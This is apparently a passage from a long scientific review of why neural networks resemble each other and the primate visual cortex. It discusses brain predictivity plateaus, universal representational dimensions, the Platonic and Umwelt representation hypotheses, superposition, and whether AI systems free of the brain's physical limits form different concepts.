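These properties all change together from the sensory areas towards the prefrontal cortex, so the correlations largely measure one trend in different ways. A simple explanation is that V1 represents local features, which can be learned from almost any image, while higher areas represent combinations that take more examples to learn. An infant's brain could develop in the same order for this reason, or because myelin and other physical features mature on a schedule set by genes. Comparing the network with adult brains can't distinguish these explanations.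 Raugel and colleagues note that distinguishing them would require recordings from infants and children.

Human development could also affect a network through its training images, as in the MIT study that trained networks on blurry grey images first. *Linking retinal sampling in neural encoding models to temporal profiles* cites work in which training on blurred images, as a stand-in for peripheral vision, helped networks predict human brain scans and recordings from monkeys. It also describes a network that sampled images finely at the centre and coarsely at the edges, as the retina does, and developed a hierarchy of receptive fields like that of human vision. Because these limits of the eye change the input, a gain in brain predictivity would support both the physical-constraint and the environment-statistics explanations.

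### Where brain predictivity levels off

The gains from size in DINOv3 shrank as the networks grew. Each step in the table roughly quadruples the number of parameters. The first step added 0.005 to the score, the second 0.004 and the third 0.002.

Beyond some point, better performance on the training task also stops improving a model's match to the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reviews earlier work in which models' scores on Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their match to brain and behavioural data, rose with ImageNet accuracy and then levelled off among the most accurate models. But among studies using representational similarity analysis, one found that neither scale nor architecture significantly improved the match to human similarity judgements, and another found that more complex models matched brain activity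 less well. Mahner and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between a network's universality and either its accuracy or its size.

A plateau could mean that models have reached the noise ceiling, that they have learned everything about the brain that can be learned from photographs, or that they lack something the brain has. Noise can't be the whole explanation. *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) used RSA to compare 14 convolutional networks with human brain scans. Some networks fully captured the lower-level representation of real-world objects, but none fully captured the higher-level one. None fully captured the representation of artificial objects at either level. Changing the architecture or training, or adding recurrent connections, made no difference.

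*Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) found that networks with the same architecture but different objectives and training data could predict brain activity about equally well, even though they arranged their intermediate computations very differently. In CLIP, which learns from images and captions, successive layers matched successive stages of the visual system. In networks trained to classify images or divide them into regions, this correspondence was partly out of order.

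### What an untrained network can do

Architecture could matter a great deal before training even if it matters little afterward. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner tested this in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025) by comparing dozens of networks with random weights and many channels per layer against recordings from monkeys and humans. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that convolutional networks with particular changes in dimensionality matched the recordings almost as well as classic trained models.

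In *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1*, Leutengger (2026) trained copies of one convolutional architecture with four learning rules and compared them with brain scans of three people viewing 720 images. An untrained network matched primary visual cortex (V1) as well as one trained by backpropagation, the standard method. Comparisons with V1 may therefore reveal little about the effects of training, at least with measurements this coarse.

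These results fit with Conwell's if training can make up for a less suitable architecture. A convolutional network starts with local filters that repeat across the image, whereas a transformer has to learn to use local structure. Both reach similar scores when trained on enough photographs. The effect of architecture would then depend on the amount of training.

It's also unclear whether the untrained networks support the explanation from constraints or the one from environment statistics. Convolution seems like a constraint because it is part of the network's design, but it works because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. The designer has built that environment statistic into the architecture, much as evolution may have done with the orientation-selective cells of newborn kittens.

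The fitted map also accounts for some of a random network's match to the brain. A wide random network has thousands of different features, and fitting can select and weight those that happen to suit each part of the brain. Testing on new photographs guards against overfitting, but the fitting is still a kind of training, with brain recordings as the target.

### Dimensions that many networks share

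In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) asked which parts of a network match the brain best, rather than which networks do. They split the activity of each layer into its principal components, which are independent directions of variation, and obtained more than 200,000 across all their networks. They gave each component a universality score, which measures how well the activity of other networks predicts it, and a brain similarity score, which measures how well brain scans of eight people predict it.

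The analysis used three separate sets of networks: 20 that differed only in their random starting weights, 19 that differed only in architecture and 9 that differed only in task. In every set, most components were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain, but a small number scored highly on both universality and brain similarity. The correlation between the two measures was between 0.61 and 0.68.

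Chen and Bonner found almost no components that were brain-like but rare among the networks. If the brain's representations depended on one particular architecture or task, the networks with that architecture or task should have had brain-like components that the others lacked. Chen and Bonner also reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions and compared it with the brain by RSA. The reduced networks matched the brain as well as the full networks had, or slightly better.

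The shared dimensions represented categories of content as well as edges. In the second-to-last layer, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs into people, sports, animals and food, and their geometry correlated at 0.37 with that of written captions. The correlation was zero for the 100 least universal dimensions. When Mahner and colleagues asked people to label dimensions, the raters could find no theme in 78 percent of the least universal ones, compared with 4 percent of the most universal.

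Untrained networks also had shared components, because passing photographs through random filters produces some of the same patterns every time. But these components mostly tracked broad gradients of light and matched the brain much less well than those of trained networks. The statistics of photographs are therefore enough to produce agreement between networks, but agreement on brain-like dimensions requires learning.

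Part of the main correlation arises because strong components, which account for a lot of a network's activity, are easier to predict from anything, including another network or a brain scan. When Chen and Bonner controlled for each component's rank by strength, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. *Representation Biases* adds a reason for caution about strong components in general, since networks represent some features more strongly than others for reasons such as simplicity or frequency in the data, rather than importance to the task.

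Mahner and colleagues also found that agreement between networks is far from complete. The most universal of their 8,100 dimensions had a universality score of 0.54, about 64 percent of the maximum set by repeated runs of a single model. Dimensions specific to one network contributed as much to its similarity structure as universal ones did.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *universal dimensions of visual representation*, called Chen and Bonner's results some of the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The results support part of that hypothesis, because the shared dimensions survive large changes in task and architecture. But nearly all the networks learned from similar photographs, so the results can't show whether a system with different experience would find the same dimensions. The Platonic and Umwelt hypotheses differ on this same question.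 In an analysis they describe as preliminary, Chen and Bonner examined networks trained separately on objects, complex scenes, faces and places. These networks still shared some dimensions, and the shared ones were again the most brain-like. Guth and Ménard, in *On the universality of neural codes in vision*, similarly found that networks trained on different image collections learned weights with similar statistics.

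### Choosing images on which networks agree

In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find images and sentences that many networks represent alike, and others that the networks represent differently. Networks matched the brain better on the stimuli they represented more similarly to one another. The researchers conclude that networks resemble brains because both converge on the same representations.

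Some of this relationship follows from arithmetic. If many networks correlate with one another at ρ on average, their average correlation with any other system, including a brain, can't exceed about √ρ. The limit is 0.9 when ρ is 0.81, but only 0.5 when ρ is 0.25, so networks that differ greatly from one another can't all match the brain closely. Networks that agree with one another may still not match the brain, so the brain data still add information.

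The experiment varied the test stimuli without changing the training. It therefore shows for which stimuli the resemblance is strongest, but not what caused it. Networks might agree on an image because it shows a common scene that they have all learned well, or because it has a single clear subject that is hard to interpret in different ways. Either would also help people's brains respond consistently.

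### Agreement after the first epoch

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, trained pairs of convolutional networks from different random starting weights and compared their representations after every epoch, which is one pass through the training images. The representations were nearly as similar after the first epoch as they would ever be, though accuracy kept rising well after that. Similarity in the earliest layers changed little even during the first epoch, because it was already high before training.

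Kapoor and colleagues argue that shared input statistics and architecture cause most of the agreement, and that the final solution to the task contributes little. This challenges Yamins and Nayebi's view that hard tasks force networks to converge because such tasks have few good solutions. The same early agreement also appeared in networks trained without labels.

That test shows that labels aren't necessary, but the objective could still matter. One epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million images, and the objective adjusts the weights throughout. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say when within the first epoch agreement appears, and that their measures might miss later changes that matter for the task. They could isolate the effect of the input by training networks on the same photographs with random labels, and the effect of the architecture by replacing the photographs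 with noise.

Networks could develop representations similar to one another's long before those representations resemble the human brain's. DINOv3 needed about 800 million images to reach half of its final encoding score, though this figure isn't directly comparable with those for similarity between networks because the architectures and measures differ.

Kapoor and colleagues also found a difference between architectures that brain predictivity would not reveal. In convolutional networks, individual units had counterparts in the other network, and randomly rotating one network's activity usually weakened the match. In one network trained on ImageNet, the best-matched layer scored 0.72 before rotation, and no layer scored above 0.58 afterwards. Rotation made no difference in vision transformers, probably because convolutional units pass through a nonlinearity that removes negative values,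 while the transformer activity they measured can be positive or negative. As in the two-neuron example, requiring activity to be non-negative would then favor a particular code for single units. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that the most common measures of similarity, including linear prediction and RSA, do not account for the tuning of single neurons. Researchers who rely on these measures could easily conclude that this constraint has no effect.

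### What nobody has varied

Kapoor and colleagues tested their networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with the wrong textures. The early layers still agreed across networks, but the deeper layers agreed less, and their agreement fell further on sets that reduced accuracy more. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* notes that researchers usually fit and test predictions of brain responses on the same kind of image. Networks that predict brain responses equally well for photographs may therefore differ considerably on other kinds of images.

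Photographs also aren't a neutral sample of the environment. People decide what to photograph, put it in the middle of the frame and upload the pictures they like. Others choose the categories and write the captions. Human vision has shaped the training images, so a network could become more human-like by learning what people find worth looking at. This is a third possible cause of similarity, besides a shared environment and shared physical constraints, and comparing one set of web photographs with another can't reveal it. Video from a camera mounted on an animal or a robot would reduce the problem.

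Mahner and colleagues add that their collection favours networks suited to tasks that people find useful. Most of the networks are deep and learn by gradient descent, and their designers borrowed from one another. A factor that all the networks share can't explain differences in their scores, even if it is important for their resemblance to visual cortex.

The physical constraints of the brain are largely missing from these comparisons. Architecture is sometimes treated as a stand-in for them, but replacing convolution with attention doesn't change the price of a spike or the length of an axon. If 162 networks all have free wiring and noiseless units, the finding that their design hardly matters tells us nothing about wiring or noise. For networks compared with recordings from the visual cortex, the design from the first section looks like this:

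| | Energy, wiring or noise limit added | No such limit added |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyday photographs** | A few, such as TDANN and VOneNet | Hundreds of networks |
| **Other images** | None in these studies | DINOv3 trained on satellite or cell images |

Margalit and colleagues found that a spatial rule made a network's representations more brain-like. Training on everyday photographs also helps. Without a comparison that tests the spatial rule on satellite images, we can't tell whether it would help as much with those images or only when the network learns from scenes like those people see.

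Filling this gap would take four networks of the same size, two trained on everyday photographs and two on satellite images, with the constraint applied to one network in each pair. Suppose the constraint raised the encoding score by 0.02 with everyday photographs. If it raised the score by the same amount with satellite images, the effects of the constraint and the images would be additive, at least on that scale. If it had no effect with satellite images, the constraint would matter only in combination with the right input, as in the model of the retina, where centre-surround filters needed both natural images and a penalty on connections.

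## One shared model of the world, or overlapping circumstances?

Two general theories try to explain why so many different networks resemble one another and the brain. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, capable systems have similar representations because they all model the same reality, while under the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, their representations are similar only as far as their circumstances overlap. Supporters of both can cite the same vision studies, such as Chen and Bonner's, which found that the dimensions many networks share are also the most brain-like. The theories make different predictions about systems unlike those researchers have already compared.

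### The Platonic argument

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, took the name from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text are the shadows in this case. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Pictures, text and sounds all come from one world.
2. A system that does many tasks well needs a good statistical model of that world.
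3. There is a best such model, and systems get closer to it as they grow and learn from more data.
4. So the representations of capable systems will become more and more alike.

Huh and colleagues propose three mechanisms behind the convergence. First, the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. Second, larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to be able to compute the best one, whereas two small networks may end up with different approximations. Third, deep networks tend towards simple fits, even though a network with billions of parameters could fit the same data in many complicated ways. Huh and colleagues suggest that this simplicity bias grows with size.

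Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each item, they found its ten nearest neighbours in each model and measured how many the two models shared. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

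A related idea is the Anna Karenina principle, named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while unhappy ones differ. Applied to networks, it means that all successful networks represent the world in the same way, and that differences are errors. The Platonic hypothesis adds that this common representation reflects reality. That claim needs separate evidence, since a shared training method could also produce the same representation in successful networks.

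### What the proof assumes

Huh and colleagues prove that convergence happens in an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of discrete events. A learner receives pairs of observations and has to judge whether they occurred close together in time or came from random moments. It does best if it gives each observation a vector such that the dot product of any two vectors equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

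PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur within the same short window. Suppose downpours and umbrellas each occur in 10 percent of windows, and occur together in 5 percent. If they were independent, they would occur together in only 1 percent, so their PMI is log 5, or about 1.61.

The proof assumes that every event has exactly one image and one description. Two images, or two descriptions, then occur together exactly as often as the events they represent, so a learner that sees only images and one that reads only text learn the same similarities between events. Huh and colleagues checked this with colours. A layout based on how often colours occur together in small photographs roughly matched the layout from language models, and both resembled the way people perceive colour.

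The argument depends heavily on the one-to-one assumption. Suppose drizzle also occurs in 10 percent of windows, but together with umbrellas in only 1 percent, so that their PMI is zero. The image learner will represent umbrellas as closer to downpours than to drizzle. If the text uses the word "rain" for both downpours and drizzle, and the two never occur together, the text learner gets a PMI with umbrellas of log(0.06/0.02), or about 1.10, for either kind of rain. More data won't remove this difference between the learners.

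The proof also uses a single probability distribution, so both learners have to encounter each event at the same rate as each other, which a bee and a person in the same garden do not. The Umwelt hypothesis is about learners with different senses and different experience, so the proof leaves out the cases in dispute.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They note that a picture can't convey a belief in free speech and that text can't fully convey a total solar eclipse. They expect representations of inputs that carry different information to agree only up to a limit, which depends on what the inputs share and on each model's capacity. They restrict the argument to systems that perform many tasks, since a program that predicts protein structures may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane. They also accept that researchers' preference for human-like AI could cause some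 of the convergence.

### The simplicity bias is a constraint

In the general formula from the first section, the tasks are part of L, the world is part of p and the simplicity bias is part of C. Two systems with the same tasks and world but different biases could develop different representations, so the Platonic hypothesis depends on the systems' biases as well as the world.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) shows how much the simplicity bias can matter. Networks received two noisy signals and a cue, and had to add up whichever signal the cue selected. Forty networks with different starting weights all found the same solution, in which the running total is a position along a line of nearly stable states. Qian and Pehlevan then trained another network on the same task, but penalised it if its activity could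 predict that of a standard network. This network solved the task with oscillations instead.

In the tasks tested, such alternative networks sometimes outperformed standard ones under difficult conditions. This counts against the Anna Karenina principle, since a network can be different without being worse. The forty networks arrived at similar solutions because of a bias in how they learned, although the task itself allowed others.

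A supporter of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that the task was too easy. In 2021 Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, that harder tasks have fewer solutions and any two solutions to them are therefore more likely to be alike. Huh and colleagues' argument from many tasks is a version of this principle, and Yamins and Nayebi later turned the principle into the theorems about minimal networks described earlier.

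Contravariance concerns two systems that solve the same task, while the Platonic hypothesis also covers systems that solve different tasks in the same world. Yamins and Nayebi expect much less agreement when the tasks differ. They also speculate that evolution keeps brains close to minimal because this saves energy. If so, contravariance applies to brains partly because of a physical constraint.

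*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) raises a good objection to the principle: fewer solutions need not be more similar. The equation x² = 4 has only two solutions, 2 and −2, but they are much farther apart than any two of the infinitely many numbers between 1.9 and 2.1. Adding tasks could likewise leave a few very different representations.

The evidence from recurrent networks is mixed. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Ann Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more similar, even as their weights became more different. But *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures in networks with the same task and loss.

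### The Umwelt argument

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal perceives it. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, extend the idea to artificial networks. Their argument has different premises:

1. No system senses or uses everything. Its senses, body, goals, experience and energy supply determine what it represents.
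2. The best representation for one set of circumstances may be a poor one for another, so no representation is best for everyone.
3. So two systems will agree where their circumstances overlap, and will differ in systematic and useful ways where they don't.

On this view, environment statistics and physical constraints are not rival explanations, because both are part of a system's circumstances.

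Bosch and colleagues first present evidence from animals. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor where people have three, and migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. However, these are mostly differences in the senses, and Huh and colleagues already accept that systems with different information won't fully converge. A better example is the Bogong moth, which has visual neurons that work as a star compass. People can see the stars too, so the difference probably comes from what the moth needs to do.

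People also differ from one another. Learning to read produces a specialised region of visual cortex, and playing a lot of Pokémon as a child can too. These differences are not errors, but a supporter of the Platonic view could say that each person has learned a different part of the same model.

Many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape. *Only Brains Align with Brains* provides stronger evidence of a systematic difference between networks and people. Each area of the human visual cortex has a pattern of similarity to the other areas that is much the same from person to person. Vision models that tied for the best match to an area often failed to reproduce its pattern, so they lack something that people have in common.

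Bosch and colleagues also cite differences between networks that started from different random weights, but this example seems to weaken their argument. Such networks can have the same data, goals and architecture, so their differences look more like the accidental variation that the Anna Karenina principle predicts.

Bosch and colleagues' most important claim is that current models form a single human-centred cluster. The models learn from photographs that people chose to take and perform tasks that people designed, and common architectures borrow features of human vision, such as its hierarchy. The models' representations might therefore be similar only because researchers have sampled a small range of circumstances, and the vision studies can't rule this out. Bosch and colleagues also predict that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not develop human representations.

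### Is the agreement as strong as it looked?

Three studies from 2026 re-examined the measurements behind the Platonic hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to what they represent. Many measures give wide networks higher scores even when the networks' activity is unrelated. Deep networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair.

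To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, and set the zero point at the score that only 5 percent of the shuffles exceeded. If that score is 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, linear CKA, compares the similarities among all items at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

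You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once. The local measure was based on which items were neighbours, while the global ones depended on numerical similarities or distances. They therefore added a global measure that doesn't compare distances between models. For each model, they found the shortest set of links connecting all the items, called a minimum spanning tree, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also grew with the models' capacity, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match closely.

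So the models seem to agree on which items belong together, but much less on how far apart they are. The tree is less global than it sounds, though, because it always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, so they looked for neighbours among 15 million images and captions instead. The share of the ten nearest neighbours common to a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5 to 0.8 percent, and most of the remaining matches in the larger collections were near-duplicates. Pairs of vision models, or pairs of language models, still shared 35 to 62 percent of their neighbours in collections of a million items or more.

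Agreement stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection. One percent of the collection is about 10 items out of 1,024 but 150,000 out of 15 million. Vision and language models therefore agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions, and the local agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction is also fairly coarse.

Recent language models also fall short of the original trend. Higher scores on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer come with the expected increase in agreement with vision models, although the trend partly continues on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction.

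The captions might leave out too much, so Koepke and colleagues generated descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer descriptions raised the agreement between vision and language models, but the improvement stopped between 100 and 250 words. By then the agreement, measured by RSA, was only 51 to 58 percent of that between vision models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models have overlapping Umwelten.

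That reading is reasonable, but even 500 words omit much of what a photograph contains, so Huh and colleagues' cap on agreement could still explain part of the gap. Some of the same-kind pairs were also closely related models, such as two sizes of one language model, which both theories predict would agree.

### Compression under limited resources

Dittrich and Kinne (2025) argue in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* that representations converge because systems need to compress experience. A system with limited resources can't store everything it encounters, so it has to find regularities. Some of these are shortcuts that work only in certain places. For instance, a network might recognise cows by the grass around them, then fail to recognise one on a beach. Dittrich and Kinne call the penalty for such failures an "exception tax".

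If a system gives the correct answer a probability of p, encoding that answer takes −log₂ p bits. Suppose the grass detector gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in a field and 0.1 on a beach, while a shape detector gives it 0.9 in both. The grass detector needs about 3.2 more bits than the shape detector for each cow on a beach. If the shape detector itself takes 1,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), the total number of bits for the detector and its answers is smaller with the shape detector after 316 such cows.

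On this account, representations converge only when the environment is varied enough to make shortcuts fail and resources are limited enough to make remembering every exception impractical. Dittrich and Kinne attribute the remaining differences between brains and networks, such as the brain's sparser activity, to different resource limits. This makes the account hard to refute, because similarities count as evidence of a common trade-off and differences as evidence of different positions on it.

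They propose a test in which researchers would keep the architecture and the basic data fixed but vary the changes a network is exposed to in training, for example by altering copies of the images. The network's match to the animal's brain should improve when these changes resemble the ones the animal encounters, and by more than the network's accuracy can explain. A positive result would fit the Umwelt hypothesis well, because which features are stable depends on the changes a system encounters. Colour, for example, is more reliable for an animal active by day than for one active at night.

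### Can either theory be wrong?

When very different systems have similar representations, a supporter of the Umwelt hypothesis can always look for something the systems' circumstances have in common. Bosch and colleagues explain the similarity of current models by constraints that "overlap on a deeper structural level". They also allow that all animals may share a few representations, such as those of solid obstacles. With so many circumstances to choose from, someone who has already seen the similarity will probably find an overlap to explain it. This is the problem of post hoc selection again, and researchers can solve it the same way, by stating how much two systems' circumstances overlap before measuring how similar their representations are.

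Supporters of the Platonic hypothesis can similarly explain away a disagreement between two systems by saying that the systems are too small, have learned too few tasks or lack some information. But the hypothesis also predicts that representations become more alike as systems become more capable, which researchers can measure. Koepke and colleagues' results with recent language models count against this prediction, although they increased the ability of only the language models and compared them with an existing family of vision models.

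For now the evidence fits the Umwelt hypothesis better, partly because that hypothesis rules out less.

### An experiment on which the theories disagree

Comparing images with text can't answer the question, because the two carry different information. A better experiment would put every network in the same simulated world with the same camera. The researchers would write two long lists of tasks, one about naming and describing objects and the other about flying, foraging and finding the way home. Pairs of networks would share none, half or all of their tasks. In additional pairs, both networks would have the same tasks, but only one would have a penalty on activity, to imitate the energy neurons use to fire.

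The researchers would repeat this with larger and larger networks, giving them more data and more tasks from their lists. For each pair, they would measure the share of nearest neighbours that the two networks had in common in a collection of millions of images, and divide it by the share for two networks that differ only in their starting weights. A ratio of 1 would mean that the difference in circumstances had no effect.

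| Pair of networks | Platonic prediction as networks grow | Umwelt prediction as networks grow |
|---|---|---|
| **No tasks in common** | Ratio rises towards 1 | Ratio levels off well below 1 |
| **Half the tasks in common** | Ratio rises towards 1 | Ratio levels off at a higher value |
| **Same tasks, penalty on one network only** | Ratio rises towards 1 | Ratio levels off below 1 |

Both sides would have to agree on the largest network size in advance, or supporters of the Platonic hypothesis could always ask for a bigger one. If the ratio reached 1 for networks with no tasks in common, supporters of the Umwelt hypothesis could still point to the shared images and architecture, but they would have to give up the claim that goals shape representations. If the ratio stayed below 1 only in the last row, different physical constraints would prevent convergence even though different goals did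 not.

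## Whether AI systems without the brain's limits diverge from human concepts

Brains and large AI systems work under very different physical constraints, which suggests an argument in three steps:

1. People's abstractions depend partly on the brain's limits.
2. Large AI systems don't have those limits.
3. So they may form different abstractions, even from the same data.

If this is right, telling an AI system what people care about would be harder than the natural abstraction hypothesis implies.

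The evidence for the first step is stronger for how the brain encodes things than for what it encodes. In the cases examined so far, constraints mostly influenced the tuning of neurons, their connections and their layout. Nobody has shown that the concept of a chair depends on the energy a spike uses. But limits also affect which information the brain keeps. Bosch and colleagues cite an estimate that a brain would have to be about ten times as large to process the whole visual field as sharply as its centre. People therefore discard detail that a network with a good camera could keep.

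### Which limits AI systems have

The second step is only partly true, because AI systems have limits of their own:

| | Brain | Typical large AI model |
|---|---|---|
| **Activity** | Every spike uses energy | No penalty for an active unit |
| **Connections** | Synapses need upkeep and axons take up space | No penalty on length, but weight decay discourages large weights |
| **Units** | Many neurons, mostly quiet | A fixed width, often a few thousand units |
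| **Noise** | Present whenever neurons fire | Present in training, mostly absent in use |
| **Precision** | Coarse, because firing is noisy | Numbers of limited precision, often 16 bits or fewer |
| **Overall budget** | Energy from food | Computing time and money |

Computer chips use electricity too, but this rarely gives a network a reason to keep its activity low. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, point out that conventional hardware carries out every operation however weak the connection is, so inactive or redundant weights save nothing. They also cite work in which researchers removed large fractions of the weights in the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG-16 with almost no loss of accuracy. Some language models run only part of the network for each word, which saves computing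 time but doesn't penalise activity within the part that runs.

### Superposition

Finite width is the limit with the best-studied effect on a model's internal code. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition as representing more features than a network has dimensions, which for a single layer means more features than units. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text mentions a dog. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that language models must represent more than fifty thousand words and word fragments, as well as more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions.

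One unit can store two features, such as "mentions a dog" and "is in French", if each is zero for most texts and positive for the rest. The unit's activity can be the first feature minus the second. Keeping only positive values then recovers the first feature, and flipping the sign before doing the same recovers the second. Recovery fails only when both features are present, which happens in one text out of 10,000 if each occurs independently in 1 percent of texts. A purely linear readout, however, leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

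In a wider layer, each feature has its own direction in the space of possible activity, and these directions overlap slightly. If m units store many more than m features, at least two directions must overlap by about 1/√m or more. This minimum is about 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000. The error from overlap depends on its square, so it should fall in proportion to 1/m. Liu, Liu and Gore found this relationship in small test networks, and four families of open language models also fitted it.

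A shortage of units can change either which concepts a network represents or only how it encodes them, depending on what other limits apply. With strong weight decay, the test networks represented only the most frequent features, so they lacked some concepts altogether. With weaker decay, or with a term that pushed the weights of neglected features to grow, they represented nearly all the features, but in overlapping directions, which made the code more tangled.

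The brain seems to be limited more by how many spikes it can fire than by how many neurons it has. For example, each odour activates only a few of the fly's many Kenyon cells. A language model, by contrast, has a fixed width but unrestricted activity, so it can pack many features into units that are active for almost every input. Much of that activity can also be negative, which removes one of the pressures that favour neurons tuned to a single variable.

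Many neurons in mouse cortex respond to mixtures of variables, so this contrast is not absolute. But such mixing doesn't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues note that rotating a code can make every unit respond to several features even when the features' directions don't overlap, as in the mixed code for two neurons. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) say in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that it is uncertain whether brains use superposition at all.

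### Have better vision models become less like brains?

The best-known evidence of divergence comes from image classifiers. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that getting better at naming objects no longer makes networks better models of primate vision, and sometimes makes them worse. They report three measurements.

On the Brain-Score benchmark, networks predicted neurons in monkey inferior temporal cortex better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70 percent, at which point they explained about half of the neural variance. Scores fell among more accurate networks.

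For the second, researchers recorded from IT while monkeys looked at different parts of natural images, and mapped how strongly each part drove the neurons. Linsley and colleagues compared these maps with hundreds of networks. Of these networks, 111 were about as accurate as people at naming objects, and four were more accurate. Again, the match to IT first rose with accuracy and then fell. EVA-02, a network from 2023 with superhuman accuracy, matched IT only about as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

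The third measurement comes from an online game in which people marked the parts of a photograph they found most useful for recognising the object. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. An adversarially trained network matched people most closely, accounting for about half of the variance in their marks. More accurate networks matched less closely, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

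Linsley and colleagues suggest that large networks have found visual strategies that a biological visual system would struggle to use. Their examples don't show this, though it would fit the divergence argument well. People can see a watermark, for instance, but don't treat it as part of the object, whereas a network may learn to associate it with a particular label.

The lack of these limits can't explain the reversal by itself either, because the early networks also had no limits on energy or wiring, and they were becoming more brain-like. Those limits may matter only once a network is very capable, but none of the three measurements tests this. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to rely on the image regions that people had marked. These networks matched IT better without any added limits on energy or wiring, so training that includes enough human information can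 reduce the gap.

Other studies found less sign of a decline. *Alignment between Brains and AI*, a 2025 study of 594 vision models and 36 language models, reports a correlation of 0.53 between vision models' ImageNet accuracy and their match to the brain. It describes diminishing returns rather than a reversal. This result and the reported decline could both be right, because the correlation across all the models can be positive even if the match worsens among the most accurate ones.

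How closely models appear to match brains also depends on the measure. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, V-JEPA 2, a recent family of self-supervised models, had the highest scores against human brain scans. Under linear prediction, the best models matched a person's brain at least as well as another person's brain did. RSA showed no comparable sign that models had reached that level.

Superposition might also hide similarities. Longon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a long list of features with only a few active at once. This improved predictions of human brain scans by 13.9 percent for a standard convolutional network and 3.5 percent for a vision transformer. They speculate that the most accurate networks have more superposition, which could explain why gains in accuracy stopped improving predictions of brain activity.

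But Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that similarity between models rises with size because larger models have less superposition. The two proposals don't strictly conflict, since one concerns accuracy and the other size. Still, superposition is a weak explanation for either trend until someone measures it in the models concerned. Running sparse autoencoders on networks from both sides of Linsley and colleagues' turning point would be a direct test.

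### Language models and human similarity judgements

In the third step of the argument, people and AI systems learn from the same data. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and the brain's limits influenced what those people noticed and named. Human limits can therefore affect a model through its inputs p in the general formula, even if its own costs C are completely different.

Researchers often compare concepts with an odd-one-out task. People see three objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, and choose the one least like the others. More than 12,000 people made 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects, and a statistical method reduced the choices to 66 dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists these dimensions, which include "animal-related", "food-related" and "long or thin".

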